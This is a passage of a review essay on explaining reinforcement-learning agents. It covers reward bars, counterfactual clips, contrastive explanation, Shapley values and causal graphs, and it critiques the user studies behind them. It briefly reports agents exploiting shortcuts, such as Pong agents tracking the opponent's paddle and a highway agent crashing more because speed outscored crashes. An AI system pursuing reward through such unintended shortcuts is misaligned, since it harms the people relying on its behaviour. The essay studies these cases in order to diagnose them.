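The comparison between random and HIGHLIGHTS moments is fairer, since both groups saw the same format. But for each agent, the researchers used only one set of HIGHLIGHTS moments and five or ten random sets. As in Amir and Amir's experiments, a single lucky or unlucky clip could have affected everyone in a HIGHLIGHTS group.

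### Bars that may describe another policy

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the rule that made the gold-and-treasure agent wait forever. Their reward bars may therefore include rewards that the agents would never collect.

Participants could therefore have read the charts correctly and still learned something false. The bar for changing lanes, for example, might include many lane changes that the car does not make because it chooses speed instead. Large enough errors could have changed the ranking of the bars, but Septon and colleagues do not report how the bars compared with the rewards their agents later earned.

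The earlier version of the paper reports one check, in which a highway agent trained with separate reward components earned an average reward of 39, against 38 for an agent trained on the total reward. Decomposition therefore did not make the agent drive worse, but the check did not test whether the individual components were accurate.

Septon and colleagues also take their results as support for intrinsic explanations over post-hoc ones such as saliency maps, but the two studies do not justify this conclusion. Bars are easier to read than heat maps, they appeared beside still images instead of over moving ones, and they contained the answers to the questions. Any of these differences could explain why bars helped and maps did not.

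### Showing what the other action would have led to

A different combination comes closer to using both methods fully. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, introduced contrastive highlights, which show a clip of what the agent did together with a clip of what would have followed another action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, describe nearly the same method in more detail under the name COViz. It adapts DISAGREEMENTS, the algorithm for comparing two agents, to a single agent:

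1. Run the agent in a simulator. In every state, find its best and second-best actions.
2. Make the agent take the second-best action once, then let it follow its normal policy for seven steps, and record where it goes.
3. Return to the original state and let the agent continue with its best action.
4. After 200 simulations, pair each detour with what the agent really did, and keep the four highest-scoring pairs that do not overlap too much.

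Here the foil is the agent's second-best action, which Amitai and colleagues regard as the most likely alternative. A developer could choose the worst action instead, or let the user pick one. The score for a pair is

$$\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|,$$

where $s^{p}_{i+k}$ is the state the agent reaches $k$ steps after its chosen action, $s^{q}_{i+k}$ is the state it reaches $k$ steps after the foil, and $V$ is the agent's own estimate of how good a state is.

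For the car behind the lorry, the clip would show a green car overtaking and a red outline that starts in the same place but stays behind the lorry. If the agent values the green car's position after seven steps at 6.5 and the red outline's at 5.5, the pair scores 1. If the red outline instead overtook a moment later, both would end up in almost the same place and the score would be close to 0.

When Amitai and colleagues chose states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the car usually returned to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two clips in a pair looked nearly identical. This problem is one reason they scored pairs by where the car ended up. They suggest forcing several actions in a row in future work, because in many environments a single different action makes no visible difference.

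The clips fit reward bars well because both concern the same behaviour, a single chosen action followed by the agent's usual policy. A COViz clip shows the first few steps of one possible future, and the bars are meant to estimate the average component rewards across all such futures. In the lorry example, the bars might show a progress value of 9 for overtaking and 6 for following, and the clip would show the green car pulling away.

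This holds only if the component values are accurate. Amitai and colleagues also used HRA, so their clips showed the car's actual policy, but their reward bars may not have reflected it.

### Bars and clips together

Amitai and colleagues tested this combination on highway drivers with the same reward settings as The Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused. Participants again judged which kinds of reward each agent cared about more. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation for all three agents. In the second, each of 49 people saw COViz, reward bars and the combination, with a different agent each time. The table gives the share of correct answers:

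| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary video only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, combining COViz with reward bars led to significantly more correct answers than either alone ($p < 0.001$). COViz alone and bars alone did not differ significantly. These results are more encouraging than those of Septon and colleagues. They also address the question that still images left open, because people saw bars and moving clips of the same decision.

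Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, after they had practised with the other two explanations. But practice can't explain the result of the first study, where each person saw only one type of explanation, and the percentages in the two studies were almost the same.

A difference in the bars is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. According to the paper, the group with bars alone saw the reward components of the chosen action, while the combined group saw those of both the chosen action and the foil. If so, the combined group had a second set of bars as well as the clips. Some of the improvement from 45% to 64% could then come from comparing bars, which doesn't require video.

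The task favoured the bars because it asked about reward components, which makes the improvement from adding clips more impressive. The clips may have helped because people used them to check how they had read the chart. One participant said that the two explanations helped together but that each had been much more confusing separately.

Amitai and colleagues report that the combination helped most with Agent 1, which they call tricky because its first preference, changing lanes, is closely related to its second, driving in the right-most lane. But their table of rewards gives Agent 1 only 3 points for changing lanes and 8 for the right-most lane, which would make the right-most lane its first preference. The description fits Agent 3 much better, since it gets 8 points for changing lanes and 5 for the right-most lane. This may just be a numbering mistake in the text, but it would matter more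 if the same mistake had affected the answer key.

The advantage of showing both also depended on which states were chosen. In a repeat of the study with randomly chosen states, all the explanations were useful when the state was informative, and they did not differ significantly. When the state was uninformative, only people who saw the combination did better than guessing.

### One set of experiments or two?

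The results for contrastive highlights also seem to support combining the two, though this support may not be independent. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* reports two studies, one in which each person saw a single type of explanation and one in which each person saw all three. In both, reward bars and clips together did significantly better than either alone.

However, the two papers probably describe the same experiments. They have the same three authors, the same scoring formula and the same two designs. The contrastive highlights paper reports 90 participants in the first study and 50 in the second. Amitai and colleagues kept 88 people in the three matching groups of their first study (30, 31 and 27) and recruited 50 for the second. Their first study also has a fourth group, which saw only a summary video and may have been added later.

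This connection remains an inference, because neither paper mentions it and the COViz paper does not cite the other. The safest approach is to count them as one pair of studies, which means the evidence that bars and clips work better together comes from about 160 people, three reward settings and one simulated highway.

### People liked the combination least

The combination produced the most correct answers, but in the second COViz study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, while 28 ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination too confusing. Amitai and colleagues think people had to take in too much at once. This explanation fits the time pressure and mental effort that Anderson and colleagues had measured.

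Satisfaction ratings were also a poor guide to which explanation worked. In the first study, people who saw only a summary video gave it an average of 5.4 out of 7, the highest of any group, but answered just 31% of the questions correctly. People who saw reward bars and a summary together gave an average of 5.29. Neither satisfaction nor confidence differed significantly between groups. Septon and colleagues likewise found that reward bars improved people's answers without making them more satisfied than HIGHLIGHTS videos did.

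Several of these researchers suggest letting people ask for detail instead of showing everything at once. Huber and colleagues would start with a summary and add saliency maps on request, and Amitai and colleagues would reveal information in stages. With a self-driving car, a passenger might watch a clip of the car overtaking and open the bars only if the manoeuvre seemed odd. This would spare people a chart for every obvious decision. However, they would never see the bars for a decision that looks sensible but rests on a mistaken expectation. Eight people found one such expectation, of friendly damage, by studying the bars.

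## Can an explanation of one agent say why it succeeds?

The studies of reward bars and clips mostly asked people what an agent prefers. Explaining why the agent earns a high return is harder, because it requires identifying a cause. A simple argument from the philosophy of explanation suggests that an account of one agent can't do this. The argument is mostly right, although bars and clips do provide part of the explanation.

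### Why this rather than that?

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people normally explain it by the spark alone. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton attributes such choices to an implied comparison in the question. People often want to know why something happened rather than some alternative, called the foil. In one of his examples, Smith contracts paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, this explains why he fell ill rather than Jones. If both men had it, it still caused Smith's illness but doesn't explain the difference between them.

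Rachum and colleagues apply the idea to agents and call the resulting rule Lipton's difference condition. Under this rule, to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause that is in the history of the first but not in the history of the second.

The cause that explains an outcome depends on the foil the outcome is contrasted with. Khalifa points out that the explanation of why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from the explanation of why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. People can ask both kinds of question about an agent, such as why one self-driving car scores higher than another, or why the same car does well on motorways and badly in towns.

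### The case against

Given the difference condition, the argument has four steps:

1. To ask why an agent succeeds is to ask why it does better than some less successful agent.
2. The answer has to cite something that contributes to the first agent's success and that the second agent lacks.
3. Reward bars show the first agent's forecasts for its own actions, and a policy summary shows the first agent's behaviour. Neither contains anything about the second agent.
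4. Neither can therefore show what the second agent lacks, so neither isolates a cause of the difference.

A clip of the car behind the lorry might show it overtaking smoothly, and its bars might show a large expected gain from progress. If a second car with half the score overtakes just as smoothly and its bars show the same expected gain, the difference in score comes from some other situation, perhaps roadworks. Nobody could learn this from the first car's clips and bars.

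An RDX and a COViz clip each contain a foil, but the foil is another action by the same agent. These explanations can satisfy the difference condition when the question is why the car overtook rather than followed, but not when it is why one car outscores another. DISAGREEMENTS comes closer because it includes a second agent and shows where the two would act differently.

Even comparing two agents is not enough to explain why one scores higher. Lipton compares contrastive explanation with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which two cases share every possible cause except one, but he concedes that real cases seldom differ in only one way. A Pac-Man agent trained for 2,000 episodes may treat ghosts, power pills and dead ends differently from one trained for 400. A viewer who watches both could list these differences without knowing which produced the extra points.

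### What bars and clips do explain

However, not every "why" question needs a comparison with a less successful agent. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis distinguishes plain "why" questions from contrastive ones. He holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, so a partial account can still be an explanation.

Bars and clips can both provide information about why an agent succeeds. If the component values are accurate, the bars show which kinds of reward the expected return comes from. A Pac-Man agent that gets most of its return from eating ghosts succeeds in a different way from one that clears the maze. A clip can show the skill in use, such as drawing ghosts towards a power pill before turning on them. Viewers may also supply their own foil. Someone who has often lost at Pac-Man can compare the clip with their own less successful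 play.

These explanations help show how the agent earns its return, which is a good part of what people want to know when they ask why it succeeds. That may be enough for a buyer. But they don't show why the agent earns more than another one, or whether it could do without the skill in the clip. A developer who wants to repair a failing agent needs to know both. Lipton makes a similar point about a car that belches black smoke. A full account of the smoke would include many causes that also keep the car running, so an owner who removed one of them might only disable the engine. It would be much more useful to explain why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

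A clip can also suggest the wrong skill. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, recount that agents playing Pong had learned to rely on the position of the computer opponent's paddle, which moves up and down with the ball and so indicates the ball's height. The agents played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. A clip of normal play would show only the agent returning the ball. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer who assumed that the agent was following the ball would not have learned otherwise from them.

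Blüml and colleagues argue that the only way to expose such a shortcut is to change the game. They ran trained agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games without further training. Most of the changes made the game easier or hardly affected its difficulty. For example, one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. Every type of agent scored significantly lower across the whole set of changes, while 128 human participants adapted far better. Each altered game provides a foil by showing how the same agent performs without something it may depend on.

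### When the ghosts chase less often

Suppose a Pac-Man agent averages 3,000 points in March and 4,200 in April. In between, its developers trained it further. Someone else also changed the game so that the ghosts chase Pac-Man less often, but the developers don't know this. They look at reward bars and a HIGHLIGHTS summary from each month.

At a typical junction, the expected loss from dying has shrunk from 15 points to 5, and the expected gain from pills has grown from 40 to 55. The March clips show narrow escapes, while the April clips show Pac-Man clearing the maze with no ghost nearby. The agent seems to have learned to keep away from ghosts.

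But an agent that moved exactly as before could have produced the same bars and clips. Its forecasts would still have adjusted to the gentler ghosts during the extra training, and it would have had fewer narrow escapes because fewer ghosts were chasing it.

To find out what happened, the developers need to run both versions of the agent in both versions of the game, with enough games in each case to average out luck. These are the scores they would find if only one of the changes had mattered:

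| Agent | Game | If only the game mattered | If only the agent mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| March | April | 4,200 | 3,000 |
| April | March | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| April | April | 4,200 | 4,200 |

So far the developers have seen only the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same scores. They need the two middle rows to choose between the explanations.

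Such tests are practical with real games. *HackAtari* (2024) describes a collection of altered Atari games, including a version of Ms. Pac-Man that cages the ghosts in the middle of the maze. If one agent outscored another in the normal game but not in this one, its advantage would probably come from how it deals with ghosts. An agent may also do badly just because caged ghosts are unfamiliar, so the comparison isn't perfect.

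Both the new game and the new training may contribute to the higher score. Suppose the March agent scores 3,400 in the April game, and the April agent scores 3,300 in the March game. Separately, the new game adds 400 points and the new training adds 300, but together they add 1,200. The extra 500 points appear only when both changes are present, perhaps because the agent has learned a route that works only if the ghosts stay away. Crediting those points to the agent alone or to the game alone would be misleading.

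### Skill, luck and a second agent

A single high score raises a similar problem, since the agent may just have been lucky. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the return from one game into three parts:

$$G = V^{\pi}(s_0) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{t} \gamma^{t+1} B^{\pi}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The first part, $V^{\pi}(s_0)$, is the policy's average return from the starting state. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. $B^{\pi}$ is how much better the next state turned out to be than the average next state after that action. Pan and Schölkopf call the sum of the advantages skill and the sum of the $B^{\pi}$ terms luck. A jackpot in a fair lottery is entirely luck, because every choice of numbers has the same expected winnings.

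This split is exact, but it doesn't explain why an agent does well in general. Over many games, skill and luck both average out to zero, which leaves only $V^{\pi}(s_0)$. If the ghosts chase less often, $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ rises, but the formula doesn't separate the agent's contribution from the game's. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, that action is also its average action, so its advantage is always zero and it has no skill by this measure, however well it plays.

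The formula is more useful with a second agent. It holds for any game, whoever played it, so one can use a weaker agent's values to judge a stronger agent's play. Let $\pi$ be the weaker policy and $\mu$ the stronger one. Luck still averages out to zero, and what remains is

$$V^{\mu}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}^{\mu}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Pan and Schölkopf note that this result, known from earlier work, follows immediately from their formula. Each term on the right is what the weaker agent would gain by copying the stronger agent's action once and then playing as usual. Over a whole game, these gains add up to the stronger agent's lead.

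The same equation holds for each reward component because it holds for any reward. Suppose a second car drives exactly like the first but always follows lorries instead of overtaking, and the component values given earlier for overtaking and following describe this second car's policy. By overtaking one lorry, the second car would gain 3 points for progress and 2 for lane, and lose 3.5 for crashing and 0.5 for fuel. Adding up such differences at every lorry, with discounting, would account for the first car's entire lead over the second.

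This is in effect an RDX with the right foil. As with any RDX, it is hard to get accurate component values for actions that the agent (here, the weaker one) never takes.

*TalkToAgent* describes a simpler way to bring in a second agent. A user can ask what would happen if an on-off controller ran the system instead of the trained agent. A language model then writes the controller, runs it in simulation and compares the outcomes. The choice of controller heavily affects what the user learns. An on-off controller may do badly because it can't make small adjustments, but this would not explain why the trained agent beats a conventional controller that can.

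### Shapley values for performance

Splitting the 500 shared points in the Pac-Man example is a case of an old problem in game theory, how to divide a joint result among its contributors. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and giving each the average of what it adds. The new game adds 400 points if it comes first and 900 if it comes second, so its share is 650. The new training adds 300 or 800, so its share is 550, and the two shares add up to the full 1,200.

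Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use this method to divide an agent's expected return among the features of a state, which are the separate things that the agent observes. Let $F$ be the set of features and let $v(C)$ be the return the agent would expect if it could see only the features in $C$. The share of feature $i$ is

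$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\left(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right).$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. The shares add up to the difference between the return with every feature visible and the return with none. They are also the only shares that meet a short list of fairness conditions, including that a feature which never changes the return gets a share of zero and that features which always contribute equally get equal shares.

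In their example, a car reads a road sign at each of two junctions. Every move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the second junction, the sign has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. Turning left reaches the destination, for a total of 9 points, while turning right takes the car off the map, for a total of −1. A car that picks a turn at random therefore expects 4 points. Beechey and colleagues compare two cars that respond differently when part of the sign is missing:

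| What the car can see | Return for car A | Return for car B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Distance only | 4 | 9 |
| Arrow only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

Car A uses only the arrow. The arrow adds 5 points whether it comes first or second, so its share is 5 and the distance's share is 0. Car B can choose correctly from either feature. The arrow adds 5 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the arrow and the distance each have a share of 2.5.

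At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so neither feature gets any credit for the return there. The arrow still determines which way the car turns, which shows that a feature can completely control an agent's behaviour without contributing to its success.

Beechey and colleagues also distinguish features that produce a return from features that only help forecast it. They trained an agent to play a small version of Mastermind, a game about guessing a hidden code. In one game, the first clue contributed to the return by helping the agent choose its next guess, but it lowered the forecast of the return because it left two possible codes where a luckier clue would have left one. Reward bars show only forecasts, so they can't separate these two roles.

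This method comes closer to the difference condition than bars or clips do, because it compares the agent with a less successful version of itself that lacks some of its information. That version is partly invented. The two cars drive identically when the whole sign is visible, and their shares differ only because of what they would do if part of it were hidden. Beechey and colleagues have to estimate this for a real agent, so they average its choices across all states that share the visible features, giving more weight to states it visits more often. The agent acts on limited information only in the state they want to explain.

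The method gives no credit to anything the agent doesn't observe. The April ghosts' weaker tendency to chase is a property of the game, not something the agent observes. The method would therefore divide the return among features such as the positions of ghosts and pills, and the developers would still not learn that the game had changed. Exact shares also take a lot of computation. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit at about twenty features, which have more than a million possible combinations.

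### Explaining a habit

Many successes and failures come from habits rather than single decisions. Rachum and colleagues describe a music service that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Nothing is wrong with the song, so explaining any single choice would miss the problem. Their proposal, *BXRL*, is to explain the habit itself.

They define a behaviour measure, $m$, as any function that gives a policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. Their measure for tailgating is

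$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[1 - \pi(\text{slow down} \mid o)\right],$$

where $D$ is a fixed set of situations with another vehicle close ahead. A car that slows down 90% of the time in these situations scores 0.1, and one that slows down 20% of the time scores 0.8. The question "why does this car tailgate?" then becomes "why is $m$ high?" A measure can also contain a foil, such as the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying in lane.

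Because the situations are fixed, a developer can calculate the measure without running the game, which would help in the Pac-Man case. If the March and April agents scored the same on several measures of how they treat ghosts, the change in the game would become the more likely explanation. This comparison would depend on choosing good situations. Rachum and colleagues warn that a measure based on overtaking from 20 metres behind might miss a car that waits until it is 10 metres behind before overtaking. They add that agents may act arbitrarily in situations they never encounter.

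Rachum and colleagues have so far proposed what to explain, but have not implemented a method that produces the explanations. They trained an agent on a simulated highway and measured its tendency to steer or accelerate into a collision. The agent first learned to survive by slowing down and keeping to the right-most lane. Later it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the crashes took away. Its return therefore rose partly because of behaviour that most passengers would call a failure.

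They also describe how one could adapt three existing methods to explain a measure. One would look for the training experiences that strengthened the behaviour, and another would use Shapley values. The third, COUNTERPOL, is the most relevant to success, because in its original form it builds the missing agent. Starting from a trained policy $\pi_0$, it searches for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

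$$\left|J(\pi) - R\right| + k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $R$ is a return the user chooses, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $k$ sets the balance between the two aims. Given the April agent and a target of 3,000 points, the method would look for a policy that scores about 3,000 and otherwise plays as much like the original as possible.

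Lipton writes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, and comparing an agent with the nearest worse policy is about as close to that as one can get. A developer could see which choices the extra 1,200 points depend on. However, several policies may be equally similar to the original and lose the points in different ways, and someone still has to inspect the differences. The nearest worse policy also might not resemble any agent that training would produce.

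### Causal graphs of a strategy game

Another approach maps which variables affect which others while the agent plays. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) does this for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and try to destroy each other. Experts first choose the variables, here the number of each type of unit on each side. The program replays the agent's games and records how these numbers change. For every pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how one affects later changes in the other, with the remaining variables held fixed. The program draws an arrow between the two if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign.

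A global graph covers all recorded games, while a local graph covers one moment and gives each arrow a strength. In one local graph, more blue barracks meant more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units meant fewer enemy heavy units. A few steps later, the blue player's new barracks produced a ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well local graphs predict an agent's next action. In a simplified version of MicroRTS, the graphs were right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a decision tree, a standard model made of yes-or-no questions. In the easier Cart Pole task, the decision tree did slightly better.

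Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps after a given moment. All eight answers were correct with a local graph and four were correct without one, although participants could look back at earlier states and see scores of each feature's importance. Everyone took part in both conditions, with different questions in each. If each person gave one answer per condition, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight, and Zhang and colleagues rightly call the evidence exploratory. One participant was confused at first because two types of unit each seemed to reduce the other, and needed help to see that the agent was choosing which one to produce.

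These graphs may help people follow a strategy, but they don't show why it wins. All the variables are numbers of units, so winning isn't one of them. The estimates are also reliable only if the variables include everything that affects both ends of an arrow. Some arrows would look the same for a poor player, since barracks produce units in anyone's game. Those arrows can't explain the difference between a good player and a poor one, just as syphilis can't explain a difference between Smith and Jones if both have it.

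A developer could learn more about why an agent succeeds by comparing the graphs of a winning and a losing agent, and then making the losing agent adopt whatever it lacked. Zhang and colleagues tried a limited version of this. From one graph, they inferred that producing more heavy units would reduce the number of enemy heavy units. They simulated this change, and a heavy unit did destroy an enemy one.

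### Success that depends on teammates

An agent in a team may owe its success to the others. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* deals with teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. Charting each robot's most likely sequence of tasks and placing the charts side by side may give a misleading summary of such a team, because the team may be unlikely to carry out those sequences together.

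Suppose two robots can deal with a fire, a victim or a blocked door, and never take the same task in the same run. Robot 1 takes the fire in 40% of runs, robot 2 takes it in another 40%, and neither does in the remaining 20%. Each robot takes the victim in 30% of runs and the door in 30%. The fire is therefore each robot's most likely task, so charts that highlight the most likely task would show both robots heading for the fire, although they never do so in the same run.

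The researchers instead combine the robots' task lists from one run into a single diagram. Each point is a task, labelled with the robots that completed it, and an arrow means that one task came before another. If a point is labelled with two robots, they did that task together. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown, because the robots share no clock.

In the 20-person study mentioned earlier, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these diagrams and 3.1 with separate charts, a significant difference. The researchers added a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order to the diagrams. The questions were about exactly those things, so the additions may account for some of the improvement. The diagrams were also far smaller. For nine robots and seven tasks, one diagram had 8 points and the separate charts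 had 534, but the diagram covered a single run and the charts covered 100.

The same system answers questions such as when two robots complete a task. It looks for conditions that distinguish the moments when the robots completed the task from other moments, and reports which tasks "must" come first and which "may" need to. In a second study, 21 people predicted the team's behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers assembled from each robot separately.

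However, the evidence does not fully support the word "must". If a team always puts out the fire before rescuing the victim, the answer will list putting out the fire as a requirement, even if the robots could have left it burning. To find out whether the order matters, someone would have to make the team rescue the victim first.

It can also be hard to tell which member a team's success depends on. Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, but any two form a majority, so all three get equal credit for passing a law. Similarly, a robot that does very little in a summary could be as necessary as the busiest one.

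Replacing a robot with a weaker one would show how much its current team needs it, but not how much another team would. For example, if the two defenders that Veronese and colleagues studied each covered a different landmark, two copies of the better defender might do worse than the original pair.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the effect of a single action on a team's outcome into a part that passes through the other agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment. It then divides the first part among the agents. If a robot opens a door, for example, most of the benefit might come from a teammate that goes through it. The comparison is still with a different action in one recorded run, so the method could explain why that run went well, but explaining why this team usually beats another would require comparing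 the two teams.
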